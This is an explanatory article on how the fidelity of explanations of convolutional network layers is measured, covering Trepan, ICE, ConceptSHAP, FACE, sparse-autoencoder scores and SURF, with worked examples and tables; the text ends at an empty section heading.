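# Fidelity as a Measure of Explanations of Convolutional Network Layers

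## What it means to explain a layer, and what fidelity asks

In research on neural networks, the fidelity of an explanation is the degree to which it reproduces what the network does. Convolutional neural networks, which are built for images, sort photographs into classes and mark possible lesions on mammograms using millions of learned numbers that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers therefore build simpler explanations, such as a short list of visual patterns or a heatmap over the image. Many of these explanations cover a single layer. Every explanation of this kind leaves something out, and a fidelity score measures how much it differs from the network's behavior as a result.

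### What a convolutional layer computes

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer passes a set of small filters over this grid. A filter is a block of learned weights, commonly three positions high and three wide, and as deep as the input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers under them, sums the products, adds a constant and, in most modern networks, replaces a negative result with zero. Each filter produces one number per position, and these numbers form a grid called a channel. The stacked channels make up the layer's feature map, which has height h, width w and c channels. The next layer takes this feature map as its input.

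ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a final feature map of 7 × 7 × 2,048. Each of the 49 positions has 2,048 numbers, one per channel, which describe roughly one region of the photograph. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions and computes each class score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages, plus a constant.

To explain layer l, one first cuts the network there. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, write E_l for everything up to and including the layer, the feature extractor, and C_l for everything after it, the head. For an image x, the whole network F is then

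$$F(x) = C_l(E_l(x))$$

E_l(x) is the feature map, and F(x) is the list of class scores before the final step that converts them into probabilities. The equation is exact wherever all the information passes through the cut. (ResNet-50 has connections that skip over layers, so a cut in the middle of one of its blocks would miss some.)

Early layers respond mostly to edges and textures, while late layers respond to object parts and other patterns that people have names for. Cutting the network at a late layer also leaves a simpler head. Zhang and colleagues favour the last feature map for both reasons. When the head only averages and sums, a given pattern has the same weight in the class score for every image. With an earlier cut, the weight can change from one image to the next, so the explanation can only give an average weight.

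### The forms an explanation of a layer takes

- Concept directions with importances are directions in the space of a layer's activations, each taken to stand for one recognisable pattern, together with a number for how much each contributes to an output. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the explainer of Zhang and colleagues splits a class score into contributions from such patterns and shows example images for each.
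- Rules or decision trees over layer features state the output as a series of conditions. An invented example would be "if channels 12 and 40 are both high somewhere in the grid, the class is zebra".
- Labels for channels attach a word or phrase to a single filter, such as "wheel" for a channel whose largest values fall on wheels.
- Saliency maps are heatmaps that mark how much each region mattered. Eigen CAM, one of two heatmap methods that Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, tried on synthetic mammograms, draws its map from the principal components of the feature map, the directions along which the activations vary most.
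- Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites the activations as a combination of few features out of a large learned set. The 2,048 numbers at one position of ResNet-50 might become a dozen active features out of twenty thousand.

These forms differ in whether they yield a prediction. A decision tree takes the features and outputs a class. A heatmap does not yield a prediction, and neither does the word "wheel". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is true of feature attributions in general. To compare such an explanation with the network, researchers must first add a procedure, called the surrogate, that turns the explanation into an output.

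### Where the term comes from

The term "fidelity" entered the field through rule extraction, the attempt in the 1990s to rewrite a trained network as something a person could read. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as producing a description that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". He used "fidelity" to mean how closely the description approximates that behavior.

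In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik used an algorithm called Trepan to turn networks into decision trees. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same class. Trepan treats the network as an oracle, submitting examples, including artificial ones that it generates, and recording the class the network assigns to each. It then grows a tree from the answers, always expanding the node with the most potential to increase fidelity. It calculates this potential by multiplying the share of examples that reach the node by the share of those on which the tree and the network still disagree. Craven and Shavlik capped the trees at 15 internal nodes.

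Their networks had a single hidden layer and were not convolutional, and the trees tested input features such as a patient's measurements or the letters of a DNA sequence. But the results show clearly what the new quantity measured.

| Data set | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Tree fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
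| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

Trepan extracts a tree without using the network's internals. Craven and Shavlik count this as an advantage, since the same algorithm could extract a tree from any other opaque classifier. Fidelity therefore began as a comparison of behaviour, with no reference to internal steps.

The idea reached image classifiers through local surrogates. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a network's behaviour near one input. Zhang and colleagues credit them with requiring that people be able to understand the features of such an approximation, and that its predictions be similar to the network's. Zhang's group then applied both requirements to a layer, using concept directions instead of pixels.

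### Accuracy, plausibility and interpretability

Fidelity compares an explanation with the network, while accuracy compares predictions with the truth. The two can differ, as in the promoter row of the table, where the tree was right on 87.6% of examples but matched the network on only 85.7%. Because the task has two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and arithmetic then gives between 5 and 6% of examples on which the tree was right and the network wrong. Those cases raise the tree's accuracy but lower its fidelity, because the tree misrepresents what the network does. The same reasoning applies to poor networks. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) holds that a good explainer needs good fidelity whether the model it explains is good or bad.

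Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a knowledgeable person would expect to see. Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, give a case where it differs from fidelity. Suppose a classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information in the background of the scan. A heatmap that highlights that background would be correct, even though it would look absurd to a radiologist looking for a tumour. A heatmap over the tumour would be plausible but false, which is arguably worse because the person checking it would have no reason to look further.

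Interpretability is whether people can understand the explanation, and it tends to fall as fidelity rises. A complete copy of the network would have perfect fidelity and explain nothing. Capping the size of Trepan's trees gave up some fidelity for interpretability. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of finding concept directions and found that principal component analysis gave the best fidelity, while people found the directions from non-negative matrix factorisation, which lets patterns add up but never cancel, easiest to interpret. Because more complex explanations tend to have higher fidelity, a fidelity score should be reported with some statement of how simple the explanation was.

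### The general form of a fidelity measure

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give a formula that covers most of these measures. They write it as an integral over every possible input, which nobody can compute for images; in practice the integral becomes an average over a finite set D:

$$\text{Fid} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} d\big(F(x),\; s(e(x))\big)$$

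Here e(x) is the explanation for input x, s is the surrogate that turns the explanation into a predicted output, and d is a distance between that output and the network's own. A value of zero means a perfect match on every input in D. In some other measures, a higher score means a closer match. For example, if d is 1 when the two outputs disagree about the class and 0 otherwise, then one minus the average distance gives Craven and Shavlik's percentage. Changing e, s, d or D can change the score.

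The explanation is the obvious one. Ten concept directions and fifty concept directions are different explanations, even if the same explainer produced them.

The surrogate is easier to overlook. For a decision tree, it is the tree itself. For concept directions, there are at least two natural candidates. One rebuilds the feature map from the directions and runs the network's own head on it. Another adds up the concepts, weighted by their importances, and skips the head. For a heatmap, Subhash and colleagues describe a common workaround: keep the parts of the input marked as important, overwrite the rest with a neutral value, and run the full network on the result. In that last case, the prediction depends mostly on the network and very little on the heatmap.

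The choice of distance can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose a network gives three images "dog" scores of 8, 5 and 1, and a "cat" score of 1.2 each time, so it classifies them as dog, dog and cat. Explanation A gives dog scores of 7, 5.5 and 1.5, and explanation B gives half the network's dog scores, 4, 2.5 and 0.5. Both reproduce the cat score. A has the smaller average absolute difference in the dog score, 0.67 against 2.33, but B agrees with the network on all three classes, while A classifies the last image as a dog. Class agreement suits someone who acts only on the label, and a difference in scores suits someone who also cares how close the decision was.

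Finally, a fidelity score is meaningful only over the range of inputs used to measure it. Craven and Shavlik average over a held-out test set. LIME measures fidelity only near one input, so an explanation can score well there and fail on another photograph. Zhang and colleagues fit a separate set of concept directions for each class, using images of that class.

With this much freedom, scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Kumar and Ahuja reviewed the methods that discover concept directions without human labels and found that each new method had come with its own new measure, and that nobody had compared the measures.

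### Activations, outputs and mechanism

The formula compares outputs. An explanation of a layer could also aim to match the layer's activations or the mechanism by which the network gets from input to output, and matching one of these does not guarantee matching the others.

Matching the activations means reconstructing the feature map without reference to the head. Zhang and colleagues find their concept directions this way, then evaluate the result on outputs. At the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, the head averages the reconstruction error over all positions and multiplies it by the class's weights before it reaches the class score. Errors that cancel across the grid therefore don't affect the class score, nor do errors in channels with zero weight for that class, but a small error in a heavily weighted channel can change the prediction.

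An explanation matches the network's mechanism if it reaches its result by the same internal steps. An explanation that relies on savannah grass doesn't match the mechanism of a network that relies on stripes, but it could still reproduce the network's outputs as long as every zebra in the test photographs stands on savannah.

The literature uses "fidelity" for these different things. Craven and Shavlik use it to mean a match of outputs, as do Zhang and colleagues. Lago and colleagues define it as agreement with the mechanisms the model used, and give "faithfulness" and "truthfulness" as synonyms. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define it as the distance between the true explanation of a decision and the approximate one an explainer supplies. They add that nobody has the true explanation for an opaque model, so existing metrics can only estimate the distance indirectly.

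Some works combine both views. Kumar and Ahuja describe a faithful explanation as one that represents the model's internal computation, and Subhash and colleagues describe it as capturing the model's true decision-making process. Yet Kumar and Ahuja's formula uses only outputs, as does Subhash and colleagues' formula for explanations that produce predictions. A reader who interprets the resulting score by the prose definition will credit the explanation with more than was measured. It helps to use "output fidelity", or simply "fidelity", for the match in outputs that these formulas compute, and "mechanistic faithfulness" for a match in internal steps.

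## Fidelity measured by rebuilding the layer's activations

One of the two surrogates for concept directions tests how much the concepts leave out by rebuilding the feature map from them and running the network's own head on the result. If the class scores barely change, the missing information had little effect on the output.

### How ICE rebuilds a feature map

Zhang and colleagues designed their explainer, Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), around this operation. An earlier method, ACE, clustered segments of images and discarded the irrelevant ones, which made it hard to get from the explanation back to a prediction. ICE instead works on the feature map. The procedure for the last feature map of ResNet-50 is as follows.

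1. Pass images of one class through the feature extractor. Each image yields 49 positions with 2,048 numbers each.
2. Stack the positions into a matrix V, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. A thousand images give 49,000 rows.
3. Factorise the matrix as V = SP + U. With ten concepts, P has ten rows of 2,048 numbers, which are the concept directions. S has ten numbers for each position, the concept scores. U is the residual, and the factorisation looks for the S and P that make its squared entries add up to as little as possible.
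4. For a new image, keep P fixed and compute only the scores. This compresses the feature map from 100,352 numbers to 490.
5. Multiply the scores by P. The product has the shape of the original feature map but lacks the residual.
6. Run the head on the product and compare its output with the network's.

If R stands for the compression and R′ for the step that inverts it, the approximate network is

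$$\hat{F}(x) = C_l\big(R'(R(E_l(x)))\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues use one measure for predicted classes and another for class scores. Over a set of images I, they are

$$\text{Fid}_c = \frac{\#\{x \in I : F(x) = \hat{F}(x)\}}{\#I} \qquad\qquad \text{Fid}_r = \frac{\sum_{x \in I} |F(x) - \hat{F}(x)|}{\sum_{x \in I} |F(x)| + \epsilon}$$

F(x) is the predicted class in the class measure and the score of a single class in the relative error. Better fidelity means a higher class measure and a lower relative error. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

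Suppose the network gives four images scores of 8, 6, 5 and 1 for their class, and the rebuilt maps give 6, 6, 4 and 2. The differences add up to 4 and the original scores to 20, so the relative error is 0.2. If three of the four images keep their predicted class, the class measure is 0.75. The relative error sums over the images before dividing, so images with high scores dominate it. The last image's score doubled from 1 to 2, but this adds only as much to the error as the third image's drop from 5 to 4. Averaging the four images' separate relative errors would give 0.36.

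When the head only averages and sums, the loss from rebuilding has an exact expression. Write GAP for the average over the grid, W for the weights of one class and b for the constant:

$$C_l(V) = \text{GAP}(S)\,P\,W + \text{GAP}(U)\,W + b$$

The product PW contains the concept importances, and GAP(U)W is the part of the class score that is lost when the residual is dropped. The fidelity score does not depend on the importances, because the rebuilt map goes directly through the head.

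### Clustering, principal components and non-negative factors

Zhang and colleagues tried three compression methods: k-means clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They used two ResNet-50 networks, one for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection and one for 200 bird species. For every class, they fitted separate compressions with 5 to 50 concepts, in steps of five, and measured fidelity on images they had not used for fitting.

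Fidelity rose with the number of concepts. PCA had the best fidelity on both measures. NMF came close to PCA but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew, and k-means was worst. The class measure was fairly lenient because only the top five classes counted as candidates.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the approximate networks as classifiers. With 30 or more concepts, the PCA and NMF versions lose 2 to 5% of accuracy. Where a correct explanation matters more than that loss, they suggest discarding the original head and deploying the approximate network, so that the explanation has 100% fidelity to the network in use.

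PCA's lead has a mathematical basis. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats k-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as solutions to the same problem of rebuilding the activations with the least squared error, but under different constraints. K-means describes each position by a single concept. NMF allows several concepts to be combined but excludes negative numbers. PCA only requires its directions to be at right angles to each other, and by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem no other set of equally many directions rebuilds the same data with a smaller squared error. Unlike NMF, PCA also subtracts the average activation first and adds it back at the end.

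The theorem is about activations, so it doesn't guarantee that PCA will also win on outputs. Nor does a small error make the directions good in other respects. Fel and colleagues applied the three methods to the penultimate layer of several networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. These are their figures for ResNet-50, where lower is better in every column:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Change in concepts between subsets of images | Distance of rebuilt from real activations |
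|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

PCA's directions changed most when Fel and colleagues extracted them again from other images of the same class. PCA's rebuilt activations can also include negative values, which the layer never produces, so the head then receives a kind of input it has never received before.

Fel and colleagues also point out that PCA may not assign a direction to a pattern that hardly varies, such as a dog's head when every photograph of a dog shows it. This affects fidelity, since the pattern is still in the average activation that PCA adds back. The rebuilt map can therefore produce the right output because of something that none of the listed concepts describes.

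### Completeness and the correction for chance

ICE has a fixed way back from concept scores to activations, multiplication by P. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, learn the way back instead. At each position they multiply the activations by each concept direction and set small results to zero. They then train a small network g, with two layers and 500 hidden units, to turn these scores v(x) into a full feature map for the unchanged head. Their completeness score is

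$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g \Pr\big[y = \arg\max_k C_{l,k}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{\Pr\big[y = \arg\max_k F_k(x)\big] - a_r}$$

Here y is the image's true label, k runs over the classes, and "sup" means the best result any g can reach. The numerator is the accuracy with the rebuilt map and the denominator is the original network's accuracy, each minus a_r, the accuracy of random guessing.

The correction for guessing matters most when there are few classes. If a two-class network is right on 80% of images and a rebuilt version is right on 65%, the concepts preserve 15 of the 30 points that the network gains over guessing, which is right 50% of the time. Completeness is therefore 0.5, whereas the uncorrected ratio of the two accuracies is 0.81.

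Yeh and colleagues illustrate the completeness score with an example in which concepts are informative only together. The example has m independent features, each present half of the time, and the network outputs 1 when an odd number of them is present. All but one of the features together predict the output no better than chance, so completeness is 0 for m − 1 concepts and 1 for all m. A method that rates concepts one at a time, by how the output responds to a small change along each direction, can miss this dependence. Yeh and colleagues therefore divide the completeness score among the concepts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what a member adds to every possible group. They call the resulting measure of concept importance ConceptSHAP.

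Because y is the true label, completeness compares two accuracies and does not measure output fidelity. If the network and the rebuilt version are each right on 80% of images, completeness is 1, but they could disagree on as many as 40% of images because their errors may fall on different ones.

A high score also means less when g is learned. It shows that some decoder can recover the class from the concept scores, while a high score for ICE shows that adding the concept directions is enough. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) points out that training g also takes time, and derives a formula that needs no g for a single yes-or-no concept and a network with two classes. Say the concept appears in half of the images, and the network outputs the positive class for 90% of the images with it and 20% of those without it. Guessing the network's output from the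 concept then succeeds 85% of the time, which is the score before the correction for chance.

When the score is low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends that users label further concepts that might be relevant. If concepts score highly but make no sense to people, Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on patterns that are hard to explain.

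### When a close reconstruction changes the prediction

A small error in a heavily weighted channel can change the prediction. For example, suppose a head reads only two averaged channels, with values of 10 and 0.5. The zebra score is 0.1 times the first channel plus 4 times the second, or 3. The horse score is 0.27 times the first channel, or 2.7, so the prediction is zebra. If the rebuilt values are 10 and 0.4, the zebra score falls to 2.6 and the prediction becomes horse. If they are 9 and 0.5, the scores are 2.9 for zebra and 2.43 for horse, so the prediction is still zebra, although the error is ten times as large.

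In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in practice. They took images that ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, classifies correctly and rebuilt their activations with ICE and with CRAFT, a similar method that applies NMF after averaging over the grid. Only 40% of the "train" images kept their label under CRAFT. All the images of the "English springer", a breed of dog, kept their label, but the probabilities changed considerably, which the class measure can't detect.

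Their remedy is to add a penalty to the factorisation. In ICE's notation, FACE looks for non-negative S and P that minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert V - SP \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q), \qquad \text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, p holds the class probabilities that the head computes from the original activations, and q holds those it computes from the rebuilt ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. λ sets how much the outputs matter relative to the activations. Yeh and colleagues had already trained concept directions through the head, but to predict the true labels. FACE trains them to match the network's own probabilities, even when the network is wrong, which suits fidelity better.

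Bhusal and colleagues compared the three methods with 25 concepts each, on ten classes from ImageNet, five from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and four attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For ResNet-34, with the reconstruction error first and the divergence second, they report:

| Images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.296 / 0.359 | 0.451 / 0.240 | 0.497 / 0.220 |
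| COCO | 0.308 / 0.596 | 0.457 / 0.600 | 0.462 / 0.458 |
| CelebA | 0.148 / 0.212 | 0.498 / 0.110 | 0.375 / 0.021 |

ICE has the smallest reconstruction error in every row but never the smallest divergence. Even if FACE is left out, the ranking of two explanations can depend on whether activations or outputs are compared. In the ImageNet row, CRAFT's reconstruction error is about 50% larger than ICE's, but its divergence is a third lower.

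FACE leads in divergence partly because it is designed to minimise it. On ImageNet, its lead is small for ResNet-34 but larger for MobileNetV2, a compact network meant for phones, where FACE's divergence was 0.221, compared with 0.400 for CRAFT and 0.469 for ICE.

The penalty gives a loose guarantee. Pinsker's inequality limits the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities to at most √(2·KL). FACE's KL of 0.220 on ImageNet gives a bound of 0.66, which still allows a third of the probability to move between classes on average. For CelebA the bound is about a tenth. A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily help, because the ImageNet network lost accuracy on the rebuilt activations when λ was 1,000 or more. Bhusal and colleagues didn't run a study with people, so it is unknown whether the penalty makes concepts harder to understand.

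### Explained variance and loss recovered

Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations as well, using far more directions. An encoder computes the feature values f_i(x) from the numbers x at one position, and a decoder adds up the matching directions d_i and a constant b:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training reduces the squared error while either penalising large feature values or keeping only the k largest. (A transcoder instead predicts the layer's output from its input.) Most work on scoring these reconstructions concerns language models, but the scores apply to any layer.

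Explained variance compares activations with activations. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post on language models, defines it as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

where a is an original activation vector, â the rebuilt one and ā the average. A value of 1 is perfect, and always answering with the average gives 0.

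StefanHex, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, warned that some code computes explained variance by dividing the error by the variance for each sample and then averaging the ratios. Suppose two positions each have a squared error of 1, and their squared distances from the average are 100 and 2. The formula above gives 0.98, while subtracting the average ratio from 1 gives about 0.75. Feature maps often mix strong and weak positions like these, so readers need to know which formula was used to interpret an explained variance.

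A few extreme activations can also inflate the score. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested non-convolutional vision models that process an image as a set of patches. A single direction carried 96% of the variance. The autoencoder left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside that direction. The same arithmetic holds for any layer, including convolutional ones.

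Loss recovered brings in the output. It uses the network's cross-entropy loss L, which is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), which applies the measure to language models, replacing all activations with zeros scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Conmy, who works on sparse autoencoders for language models, explained on LessWrong that his team kept the zero baseline for continuity with earlier work by the AI company Anthropic, and because a baseline of average activations would require specifying where the average comes from.

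Zeros are an easy baseline to beat. In an image classifier with 1,000 equally common classes, a feature map of zeros produces the same output for every photograph, so the loss is at least the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. If the original loss is 1.0 and the rebuilt loss is 1.6, loss recovered is 90%, but the typical probability of the right class has dropped from 0.37 to 0.20. Average activations would be no stricter here, since they also contain no information about the individual photograph.

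The two scores can rank explanations differently. *ReSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder for language models that explains less of the variance than the standard kind but preserves the loss better when it replaces several layers at once. The same pattern appeared with ICE and CRAFT, where the method that rebuilt the activations more accurately was less faithful to the outputs.

### Sparse autoencoders on convolutional layers

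Early work on convolutional networks did not rely on either score. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Most positions in a photograph produce small activations, so Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with large activations. The learned features included curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covers. One channel responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split it mainly into a detector for each direction and a remaining double-curve feature, which shrank as Gorton raised the sparsity penalty.

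Gorton supports these findings with example images and drawn test curves. These indicate that the features are interpretable, but they don't measure how much of the layer the features capture. In two of the layers, Gorton trained on only one of several parallel branches, and later found that many features are spread across branches. Gorton calls the report very early.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied five later layers of the same network, keeping 32 active features per position. He trained on the ten strongest positions in each image and, like Gorton, judged the features mainly by looking at them. This choice of training data would matter for output fidelity because the head needs the whole grid, including the weak background positions left out of training.

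Later work measures more, but not always the same quantity. *SALVE* (2025) plots rebuilt activations against the originals for ResNet-18. It uses the activations after they have been averaged over the spatial grid, which leaves only 512 numbers per image, and a basic autoencoder rebuilds these well.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained a new linear classifier on the sparse features of a ResNet's final layer. It reached 78.28% accuracy on ImageNet, against 80.14% for a classifier trained on the original activations. The loss was mostly larger on drawings and other unusual images, such as pencil sketches, where accuracy fell from 28.75% to 25.37%. These accuracies measure how much usable information the features hold, but not whether the original head would still give the same answers. For two non-convolutional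 networks, the sparse features raised ImageNet accuracy. Fidelity can't improve on the original network in this way, because it measures how closely the results match that network's own.

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images. The network is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional design, and it identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature map has 768 channels, and the autoencoder has 8,192 features. An autoencoder with more features than channels could copy its input perfectly if nothing forced it to be sparse, so the score should be reported with the number of active features. A high score is also little evidence that each feature represents a single concept. One feature Sharma examined responds mostly to rear landing gear but sometimes to the engine region,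 and only on the Boeing 737.

Sharma then runs the head on rebuilt maps, as ICE does, to find what individual features contribute to the output. Setting a feature to zero and decoding the rest changes the output both because the feature is missing and because the reconstruction is imperfect. Sharma therefore also encodes and decodes each map with every feature left in place, to measure the change caused by reconstruction alone.

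## How the surrogate affects the score

A fidelity score measures an explanation and its surrogate together. ICE's measure rebuilds the feature map and runs the network's head on it, while ConceptSHAP's measure adds a trained decoder before the head. A reader of the explanation sees only the concepts, but the head and the decoder also affect the score. A powerful enough surrogate can reproduce the network's outputs even from a poor explanation.

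### Perfect fidelity from an unlimited tree

Decision trees show how much the choice of surrogate can affect the score. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) explains an image classifier's behaviour near a single photograph. It divides the photograph into segments, makes copies with some segments blacked out, and records the network's probabilities for each copy. It then fits a tree that predicts these probabilities from which segments are visible. The tree uses image segments rather than layer features, but the surrogate's effect on the score is a problem with any features.

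Ten segments give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different copies. A tree of unlimited depth can give each copy its own leaf and store the network's output there, which guarantees perfect fidelity. Sokol and Flach write that this "can be thought of as extreme overfitting". On 100 ImageNet photographs, they measured the weighted squared error for the top class over every possible copy. It was 0.0343 for a linear surrogate, 0.0069 for trees of limited depth and exactly 0 for unlimited trees. The zero error gives no information about how the network combines the segments, because the unlimited tree is a lookup table.

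One defense of large trees is that people can query them without viewing them whole, for instance to find out what the network would predict if the ball in the picture were hidden. But a complete tree's answer is an output that the network has already produced, so the person could query the network instead. In a pilot study, all eight participants found it difficult to extract explanations by reading even a tree of depth three, although they answered 25% more questions correctly with it than with linear explanations. A tree can need a depth of ten to reach perfect fidelity for ten segments.

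Sokol and Flach also tested a third kind of tree in the same experiment. They took the limited trees and replaced each leaf's value with the network's output for the copy in that leaf with the fewest segments hidden. These trees had perfect fidelity for those copies, but their error over all copies doubled to 0.0144.

### A surrogate that a reader could compute

Kumar and Ahuja designed their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), to keep the surrogate from doing the explanation's work. They set three requirements:

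- The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the mental calculation that takes a reader from the explanation to the prediction.
- It should use every part of the explanation. A measure that ignores the concept importances can't detect wrong ones.
- The distance should cover all the classes, and not only the predicted or the true one.

Their surrogate takes its form from the last layer of the network. If h holds the channel averages, and w_i and b_i are the weights and the constant for class i, the class score is

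$$y_i = h \cdot w_i + b_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \left( h \cdot \frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert} \right) + b_i$$

The right-hand side already has the form of a concept explanation. Each class has one concept direction, the weight vector scaled to length 1, and the importance of that concept is the vector's original length. SURF replaces these with the concepts and importances of the explanation under test. If z_{i,k}(h) is the score of the k-th concept for class i and α_{i,k} its importance, the predicted class score is

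$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, z_{i,k}(h) + b_i$$

The surrogate requires no training. With one concept for each of about 100 classes, it uses roughly 200 arithmetic operations, compared with 614,000 for ICE's surrogate and 205 million for ConceptSHAP's.

At the last layer, the ICE and SURF surrogates give identical results if each concept's importance is the product of its direction with the class weights. They differ when an explanation shows readers some other importance, because only SURF's surrogate uses the importance shown.

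SURF reports two errors, one in the class scores before they become probabilities, called logits, and one in the probabilities p. For a set D of images and n classes they are

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|D|\,n} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - \hat{y}_i| \qquad\qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}_i|$$

The logit error is a mean absolute error. The probability error is an earth mover's distance, the share of the probability that would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. It runs from 0 to 1, so it can be compared between networks, whereas the size of logits varies widely. Kumar and Ahuja report both because each can hide a failure. Averaging over a hundred logits dilutes an error in the predicted class. The probabilities depend mostly on the top class, so an explanation can get them nearly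 right while getting the rest of the logits wrong.

### A sanity check with known answers

Nobody knows the true fidelity of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose ranking by fidelity is known in advance. They used a ResNet-50 retrained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs in 101 classes. The first explanation is perfect because it is the network's last layer itself, written as one concept per class. The second keeps the concept directions but draws their importances at random between 0 and 1. The third uses random directions as well as random importances. A sound measure should give the first a perfect score, the second a lower score, and the third the lowest.

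The table gives the share of images on which the surrogate and the network choose the same class (the top-1 match), followed by the probability error. The ConceptSHAP figures are for a decoder trained with cross-entropy.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% / 0.865 | 100% / 0.000 | 100% / 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% / 0.865 | 100% / 0.000 | 97.5% / 0.862 |
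| Fully random | 97.6% / 0.125 | 3.3% / 0.882 | 1.3% / 0.883 |

ICE's measure fails in the middle row because its surrogate does not use the importances. The measure does detect the random directions, so an ICE score is still informative about directions, but it cannot show whether the importances reported with them are correct.

ConceptSHAP's measure also ignores the importances, but its other failures are more surprising. Its score for the perfect explanation is close to the worst in the table. Training evidently didn't find a decoder that gives exactly the right class scores, although one almost certainly exists. It would only have to multiply each concept score by a vector whose dot product with every class's unit direction is 1, and 2,048 channels are more than enough to meet that condition for 101 classes.

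With random directions, the same kind of decoder matches the network on 97.6% of images. Kumar and Ahuja call this result unintuitive and don't trace its cause. A likely cause is that a random direction still carries some information about the image, since photographs of different classes tend to give different values along it. A decoder with a million adjustable weights can learn which values go with which class. The rise in logit error from 1.97 to 168 supports this reading, because it shows that the decoder finds the right class even though its class scores are far from the network's. The choice of training loss matters just as much. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the decoder to match the logits instead, fidelity was about 6% in all three rows.

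The adaptation may be partly to blame. Yeh and colleagues' original decoder receives the scores of all concepts at once, while the version in this test receives the scores for one class at a time, which here is a single number. The original version would still have the general problem, since the performance of any trained decoder affects the score.

SURF is the only one of the three measures that passes, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because its surrogate is the last layer written in different notation, and the perfect explanation is that same layer. The middle row, for random importances, is more informative. Even with SURF's own surrogate, the top-1 match there is still 97.5%, while the probability error rises to 0.862. Suppose the network gives the right class a logit of 10 and the other hundred classes 0, so the right class has a probability of 99.5%. If a random importance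 shrinks the 10 to 3, the right class still ranks first, but its probability falls to 17%. The top-1 match is unchanged, while the probability error is 0.83.

### Seven methods under one measure

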